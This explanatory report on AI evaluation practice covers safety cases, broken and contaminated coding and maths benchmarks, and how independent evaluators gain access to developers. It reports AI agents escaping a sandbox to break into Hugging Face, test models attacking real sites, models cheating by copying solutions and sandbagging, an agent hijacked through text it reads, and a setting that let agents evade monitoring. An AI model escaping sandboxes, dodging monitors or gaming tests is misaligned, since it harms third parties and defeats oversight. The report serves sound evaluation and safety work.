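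Evaluations mostly belong to the checking stage, so an AI developer with an excellent test suite may still fail to consider some situations at all, such as requests sent as photographs. Oversights of this kind have caused aircraft crashes. AI developers also can't assume that their checks are reliable, because they can't verify a trained model the way engineers verify aircraft software.

Engineering practice from other industries would only partly solve this. Feakins and colleagues want developers to document design choices that reduce risk, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Nobody can calculate how such a change will affect a model's behaviour, so the developer still has to test whether it worked. But the documentation can help explain test results. If a model fails questions about viruses and the developer removed most virology papers from its training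 data, ignorance becomes a more plausible explanation than deliberate underperformance.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He would rather developers collect evidence and report risks, partly because he expects them to proceed even when they can't make a convincing case.

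Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the early papers on AI safety cases, believes safety cases mainly help researchers think more clearly. Writing one made him consider faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. But he too favours risk reports for now, since they take less work and don't require a developer to convince anyone that its system is safe. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case exposes gaps by making hidden arguments explicit. They concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

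Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases. They call such a case "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision, and say that a good case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This answers only part of his objection, because the people who write a good case still know which conclusion their employer wants.

The Google DeepMind case offers some support to both sides. The company cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to show that situational awareness matters, but left out that the paper also describes failures that don't require it. The omission may be a sign of confirmation bias, though authors also select what they cite for ordinary reasons. But because the company made its argument explicit, six people with little help from it could find the premise about employees and test it against the CrowdStrike accident, which they could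 not have done if the company had only announced that Gemini was safe.

Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover Gemini's immediate successors for four months, but the review didn't appear until April 2026, about seven months after that period ended. An explicit argument can prevent a bad release only if someone examines it before the developer decides. Until outside reviews happen that early, the developer can do some of this work itself by asking a separate team to write the strongest case against release, as the reviewers did with three "counter-cases".

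In its early work, AISI was unsure how much formal structure AI safety cases need, and expected the most important details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. For example, Google DeepMind could not have learned from even a well-drawn diagram of claims whether its configuration-file tests measured situational awareness.

### Safety cases during training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring a safety argument earlier than release. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The model can use tools and take actions during this training, so it may cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. The proposal followed several incidents, including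 one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the recommended measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. They should use versions of the model from the training run to look for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. They should also keep records of what agents do that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement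 learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, since developers would have to justify their decisions before a model is finished. To turn a list of safeguards into a safety case, the developer also has to argue that together they keep the risk acceptable, and say what would show that they don't. For example, a monitor can pause a run only if it detects the misbehaviour, so the developer needs evidence about how often the monitor misses it.

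OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it was released to customers. OpenAI had also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, because it could not yet rely on their alignment to prevent harm. Whether these safety cases come close to the standard OpenAI called an aspiration in September depends on their arguments. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

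## What it takes to keep a suite correct

A safety case can rest on a test result that was sound when the developer recorded it but no longer is. Suppose the airline leaves the evaluation suite for its booking assistant alone for a year. It changes the fee for moving a flight, so some of the expected answers are now wrong. An employee posts a few tasks on a public website, and a model developer collects them as training data. The assistant improves until it passes nearly every task. An engineer replaces the harness, and the scores shift although the model hasn't changed. Someone mistakenly connects the mock reservation system to the real one, and a test cancels a passenger's flight.

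Faults of all these kinds have affected well-known suites, and each kind damages past scores in its own way.

### Wrong answers and faulty scoring code

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three experts per problem, and OpenAI kept 500, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many public benchmarks, estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of those 500 still contained errors.

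In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

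OpenAI picked these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 confirmed cases are 16.4% of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because auditing problems that a model failed is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

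If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model at 80.9% could then improve by at most 2.7 percentage points, and most of its failures would be caused by faulty problems rather than poor programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks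 broken (27.4% of all 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An independent audit of the whole benchmark, reported in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. OpenAI's two estimates are higher, but they also include tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without those tasks, the estimates fall to about 23% and 25%, closer to the audit's range.

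OpenAI's figures also imply that the best model passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Its score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the engineers' count leaves only 482 that weren't broken. Lenient tests could explain about 69 of the 105. In the others, the model must have met requirements that its instructions left out or contradicted, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the original code.

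Even mathematics problems with a single correct answer can be hard to keep accurate. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished problems from Epoch AI. At its launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42% (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

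The two reviews may have counted different things as errors, but the rise from 5% to 42% suggests that expert review misses many errors when each problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Better models help because when a strong model keeps reaching the same "wrong" answer, reviewers have a reason to recheck the official one.

The work needed to update past scores after a correction depends on which part of the test was wrong. If only the expected answer or the scoring code was faulty, testers can rescore the saved responses without running any model. If they have to rewrite the problem, every model needs to attempt it again, including models their developers may have withdrawn.

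Errors that hardly affect an average can ruin a claim about high reliability. METR (2026) gives the example of a suite in which broken tasks hold every model's score below 98%. Using that suite to find the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would give zero for every model, however good.

### Test items in the training data

OpenAI saw signs that its training data contained test items when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", but the description didn't. While working on the problem, the model recalled that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

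To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's description, original fix and tests, and had up to 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

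All three models reproduced the original repair or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini gave details of a repair, including the exact line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, and a model that fails to recall a problem when questioned may still have learned from it. Testers therefore can't correct an old score by deleting the items a model remembers, but they can write new items of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model does worse on those.

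Preventing contamination is more reliable. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to password-protect published items and to include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the items and filter them out of training data. The canary string works only if developers run the filter.

Keeping the items private is safer, but every test sends them to whoever runs the model. When METR tests openly available models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data. A funder may also have access. OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath questions and owns them, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI can see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Anyone who calls a suite private should therefore list who has seen which parts of it.

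A model can also find the answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history later than the problem report and blocks network access. This kind of leak is easier to fix than contamination, because testers can close it, search the logs for runs that used it and repeat those runs.

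### Suites that become too easy

METR's time horizon shows how saturation can damage a measurement before any model reaches 100%. METR plots each model's success rate against the time skilled people need for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so tasks near that length determine the result.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique of METR's task suite. These tasks make up more than a third of the suite, but they provide almost no information about the time horizon of a model this strong, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, the newsletter Understanding AI reports. For an early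 version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

Two signs of saturation are a widening interval and results that depend more on technical choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

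The remedy for saturation is to add harder tasks, but models may soon master those too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite nearly saturated. METR also built MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks, with Epoch AI. A METR researcher wrote in reply to the critique that models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode during its development.

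*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The count of five long tasks therefore describes the earlier suite. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of its new results, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

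Old scores remain correct after a suite saturates, and the suite can still compare weaker models. But adding tasks changes old results. In the January revision, METR raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the new trend describes a slightly different quantity.

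METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed a very different harness, or were too weak to affect the trend. To extend the trend line back to 2019, it had to combine old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest.

### A new harness

METR also replaced its harness in that revision. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new harness, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Most of the differences were within the range of chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old harness. When METR ran three models on the new tasks, the two harnesses gave nearly identical results. It concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the shift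 in its estimates.

Any team can use this method. The airline should run last month's assistant on last month's tasks in the new harness before it tests anything else. If the score moves by six points, the team can attribute roughly six points of any later change to the harness. It should do this with more than one model, because a new harness can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Linking old scores to new ones isn't always worth the effort. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on text for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran the most important models, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results.

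Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from slightly different setups. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 problems can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of them. But developers sometimes announce leads of one or two points, so a reader comparing such scores needs to know which problems each developer used.

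### Test environments that reach the real world

The practice computers in a cybersecurity evaluation are supposed to be cut off from the internet, but in 2026 some of them weren't. A commentary in SC Media says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases where its models reached real systems from test environments run by another company. Anthropic managed to contact some of the affected organisations, and two of them hadn't noticed anything.

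OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an evaluation by the testing company Irregular. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular later said that the cases its customers had disclosed all came from one fault in one test scenario.

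The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause, a previously unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents escape from an isolated environment. A tester can prevent the Irregular kind of fault by checking the configuration, but no checklist would have included a flaw that nobody knew about.

Spot checks are unlikely to find faults this rare. If three runs in 141,000 were affected, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one. Testers therefore need automatic checks on every run, such as trying to open an outside connection before the model starts and saving the result. They can also give fictional targets names that nobody can register.

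Besides affecting outsiders, these faults affect scores. A model with internet access may have looked up a solution, or it may have failed because it spent its time attacking the wrong computer. Testers have to find those runs and then exclude or repeat them.

Suppose Irregular or a similar company discovers in December that one version of its harness allowed internet access for two weeks in August. If it stored the harness version with every run, it can list the affected customers in minutes. Otherwise its staff have to reconstruct the history from whatever logs remain, and may never be sure the list is complete.

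SC Media's commentary recommends a dated record for each run, which includes:

- the version of the harness and environment
- the network access that was really in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards, as configured for that run
- whether other customers shared the environment
- a reference to the stored logs.

The second item includes the word "really" because a contract or prompt that describes the environment as isolated records only what somebody intended, and in the Irregular case the environment was not isolated.

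The commentary also recommends that buyers put two duties into their contracts. The testing company should tell a customer about a serious fault in any system that the customer's tests used, even if someone else's test revealed it. It should also check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration on request. Both duties are sensible and require little work if the company has kept the records from the beginning.

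### What upkeep costs

Published accounts describe the labour in more detail than the money. Labour accounts for most of the expense of a long task. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task under much the same conditions as the model. It then averages the times of those who succeed. A commenter on the online critique says that obtaining the incomplete set of human times in two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years.

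Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January suite had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. At the $150 an hour that METR has elsewhere assumed for skilled work, three successful eight-hour attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would cost about $94,000, before counting failed attempts and the extra time on tasks longer than eight hours. A well-funded organisation could afford that, but the METR researcher who replied to the critique wrote that long tasks are hard to make and that the difficulty is "not just a monetary expense". Few people can complete the hardest tasks, and work that takes days usually depends on colleagues and background knowledge, which are hard to fit into a self-contained test.

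Compute is cheap for short questions but expensive for long research tasks. In one METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each run could cost up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR normally runs each task six times per model, which at that price could cost $60,000 for one model on a single task.

Expert grading adds further cost. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain real software projects reviewed patches by AI models and by the original programmers, covering only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. OpenAI's audits needed many more people. Having five engineers review each of 286 flagged tasks makes 1,430 reviews, which would cost about $215,000 if each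 took an hour at $150.

Staff time may be the tightest limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR skips some models.

AI systems can already do part of this work. The agents that audited SWE-bench Pro and the reviewers of FrontierMath found errors that earlier human reviews had missed. AI systems are much less useful for writing new tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations in November 2026, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. So the cost of finding faults will probably fall faster than the cost of writing good tasks.

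### Dividing $40,000

Suppose a company has 100 coding tasks that each take an engineer about two hours, and $40,000 to spend on them this year. It plans to test ten versions of its agent in that time, running each task once per version. Unknown to the company, 16 of the tasks reject correct solutions, about the share that OpenAI confirmed in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks therefore scores 42% instead of 50%.

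Chance also adds error to the score. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of this length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the company's agent behaves similarly and succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the standard error of its score is about 4.9 points.

The company could buy 20 new tasks at $2,000 each, which would reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points. It could instead run every task ten more times for each version, at $4 a run, which would reduce it to 4.2. Runs beyond that would hardly help, because they can't change which 100 tasks are in the suite. Neither purchase would reduce the eight-point error, so the company should repair the suite first.

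Reviewing all 100 tasks would use up most of the money. But a task that rejects every correct solution will be among those that no version has ever solved, and there should be about 44 of these: the 16 broken ones and 28 that are too hard for the agent. The company can concentrate on them:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two engineers spend an hour each on every unsolved task (44) | $13,200 |
| An engineer spends four hours repairing each broken task (16) | $9,600 |
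| Two engineers review a random sample of solved tasks (7), in case the tests are too lenient | $2,100 |
| Engineers write and try out harder tasks (6) | $12,000 |
| All ten versions attempt each repaired or new task three times | $2,640 |
| Total | $39,540 |

The hours and the prices of tasks and runs are invented, but the order of priorities depends less on them than on the share of broken tasks. If a review of the first 20 unsolved tasks finds no faults, the company should stop reviewing and spend the rest of the repair budget on new tasks. A company that wants to detect small changes between two versions, rather than measure the true score, has more reason to pay for repeated runs, because the broken tasks affect both versions alike.

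### Rules for a maintained suite

A suite needs an owner, a named person or team with the time and authority to change it. The independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro reported the problems in the benchmark's public repository and got no reply. If nobody is responsible for acting on such reports, every user has to discover the same broken tasks again.

The owner should give the suite a new version number after any change that could affect a score, including changes to the tasks, the expected answers, the harness and the statistical analysis. Epoch AI also uses its version numbers for SWE-bench Verified to show how much a change matters. The upgrade that raised scores became version 2.0.0, and later changes that Epoch AI didn't expect to affect existing scores became 2.0.1 to 2.0.3. Anyone who reports a result should include the version and the number of tasks.

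A change log records what changed between versions. Epoch AI's entry for the FrontierMath correction gives the date, the number of problems corrected and removed at each level, and a link to the old version. A log for a private suite can do the same without revealing any items. The owner should also record which past results the changes affect and whether anyone has rescored them, because a release decision or a safety case may depend on them.

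Private items need similar care. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so outsiders can see what the test is like while the rest stay out of training data. A suite's owner can also hold back a reserve of items that no model has attempted. If a model does much worse on the reserve than on equally difficult items in regular use, contamination is a likely explanation. The owner can then put the reserve into use and write a new one.

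Retiring a suite is harder because people get used to its scores. It helps if the developer decides in advance when to stop using the suite to compare models. For example, it could stop when the share of tasks known to be broken exceeds the differences it wants to measure, or when two successive models score within the margin of error of the maximum. Without such a rule, a developer can keep a flawed test while its models do well and discover the flaws only when the models stop doing well.

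The owner should audit a replacement suite before switching to it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, but only later examined Pro in similar depth and found many of the same faults. A retired suite can still be useful for regression testing. Once no decision depends on new scores from it, the owner can also publish the private items so that outsiders can check the old scores.

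## Who runs the tests and how independent they are

A developer with sound tests can still publish only the results it likes, so readers need to know who ran the tests and how free those people were to report unfavorable results. An independent evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its systems or checks its tests. But an outsider may still depend on the developer for money, access to the model or permission to publish.

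### The parts of independence

Suppose the chatbot developer hires a firm to test its chatbot again, and the chatbot still has its weakness for photographed requests. Whether the firm finds the weakness, and whether customers ever hear about it, depends on five questions:

- Who pays? If the firm hopes for another contract next year, it has a reason to word its findings gently.
- Who chooses the tests? If the developer supplies the prompts and all of them are typed, the firm will never try a photograph.
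- Who controls access? The developer may provide a version that doesn't accept images, or allow only three days.
- Who may publish? The contract may let the developer delete passages or block the whole report.
- Who can end the arrangement? A developer that can cancel at any time can stop the work when it becomes awkward. A firm that can leave and say why has some power of its own.

AI developers currently run most evaluations of their own models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this to the companies' control over the data, logs and model access that evaluators need.

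An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of tasks, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It also states that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results. The post still reported that the model cheated frequently, but readers can't tell whether the approval requirement kept other findings out.

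### Four arrangements

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation under contract, and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. Other writers draw the lines elsewhere. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count as third parties any people outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include colleagues down the corridor. The five questions are more informative than the label:

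| | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who controls access | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Contracted evaluator | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The developer | Usually the evaluator, after the developer's review | Either side, as the contract allows |
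| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within an agreed scope | The developer, while agreements are voluntary | Whoever the agreement allows | Either side, while agreements are voluntary |
| Accredited auditor (still mostly a proposal for AI) | Usually the developer | The auditor, following a published standard | The auditor, through rights fixed in advance | The auditor | Ideally not the managers under audit |

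The developer's own team knows the system best and can start work months before anyone else. It may well produce the most accurate figures, but outsiders have no way to check them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares a developer that evaluates its own products to a company that audits its own accounts. The paper also describes government oversight as weak, because regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests.

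Government institutes can hire that expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The attack succeeded about half the time, and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using and access to websites where the customer had logged in. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company chose to publish a case in which it fixed the problem, but the finding is specific and required skills from two fields.

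Some outside evaluators can test models without the developer's permission. METR marks most of its assessments as partnerships with the developer, but it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. Anyone can download and run those models, so the developers couldn't shorten the test or edit the report. However, METR got no inside information from the companies about how they had trained or tested the models.

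### Testing a model and auditing its developer

An outsider could test the model by sending the chatbot a thousand of their own prompts and counting the harmful replies. An auditor could instead examine how the developer got its 520 clean replies, and whether the people who approved the release knew about any failures.

The audit can reveal things that no test of the model would. Suppose the chatbot fails on 0.57% of such prompts, which gives it a 5% chance of having no failures on a set of 520. If the developer writes five different sets of 520 prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance that at least one set has no failures is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The published result looks the same whether the developer ran one set or five, so only somebody who reads the logs or talks to the staff will learn about the other four sets.

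*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind that METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks in Anthropic's offices attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored only activity that it had labelled as coming from a particular tool, and an agent could avoid monitoring by changing one setting to get a different label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing Claude would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

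Accountants make a similar distinction. Kim and colleagues explain that a financial audit checks a company's statements against its records, while "assurance" also examines the processes that produced the records. They want AI assurance to cover both and to run throughout a system's life. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. The method revealed problems specific to each system, but they acknowledge that two systems are too few to show that it works in general. Many other writers call both kinds of work "auditing", so anyone reporting on an audit has to say which kind it was.

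### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to conclude

| Access to | What the evaluator can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A user can get this harmful reply | What the model can do without its filter |
| An unreleased model over the internet, including a version without safeguards | The model has at least this capability | Whether customers will get the same version, and how the company uses the model itself |
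| The model's internals | Whether further training brings out more ability, and whether the model shows signs of recognising a test | Whether the company's monitoring works |
| Versions saved during training | Whether a bad tendency appeared and then dropped out of sight | Whether training removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it |
| Documents and staff | Whether the developer's claims follow from its own evidence | Whether the records and accounts are complete |
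| Live internal systems | Whether monitoring and restrictions work in practice | Whether they still work after the next change |

Each row does not necessarily include the access described in the rows before it. For example, an evaluator may see live monitoring but never get to question the model. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly of the second kind, though it also saw the model's unedited reasoning and the company's answers to a questionnaire. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from a published document.

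Charnock and colleagues recommend combining information from systems, staff and documents, because each can reveal gaps in the others. For example, a policy may require a person to review every alarm within an hour, but the engineer on duty may say that nobody checks alarms at weekends, and Saturday's alarms may still be open in the log on Monday.

More access doesn't automatically mean better evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Access lets an evaluator run checks, but a check supports a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. A team can spend a month in a developer's offices, read hundreds of documents and never run such a check, perhaps because it ran out of time or looked in the wrong place.

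METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, up from a planned two. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators published these limits, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. Readers would have had less reason to do so if they had been told only that independent experts investigated on site.

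Evaluators could measure how useful their access is by using positive controls, as testers do for hidden capabilities. The developer's staff would plant ten known faults in a copy of the monitoring system without telling the evaluators where. If the evaluators find nine, their failure to find faults in the real system is fairly good evidence that it has none, but if they find only two, it is weak evidence, however much access they have.

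### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator has access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, either by working in its offices or through an equivalent remote arrangement. Charnock and colleagues say this access should match that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They expect embedding to be more secure than remote testing because sensitive material stays on the company's devices.

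In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing access". He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could remove confidential material from their reports, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too.

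Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a business partnership, so a report that frightened those customers could hurt its own business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't show that Accenture will soften its findings, but it gives readers a reason to question a favourable report.

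### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying they would have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is a smaller promise than "employee-like" access because it covers only some of the resources that researchers use.

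| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
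| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without a fee |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

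Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about any such model. This restriction is serious because embedded assessment is most useful for judging the risks of models that a company runs before releasing them or without releasing them at all, and the public will hear only about the released ones.

Apollo's terms allow it to speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so, according to Apollo's statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence,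 but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

These terms are better in one respect than those of a pilot in the summer, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when missing material weakens a conclusion. In the pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system and published only a summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

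Critics focused on how the terms fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where employees talk to each other, and that only two of the four seem able to interview employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the commentary comes from parties to other disputes. The parent organisation of Mother Jones, for instance, has sued OpenAI.

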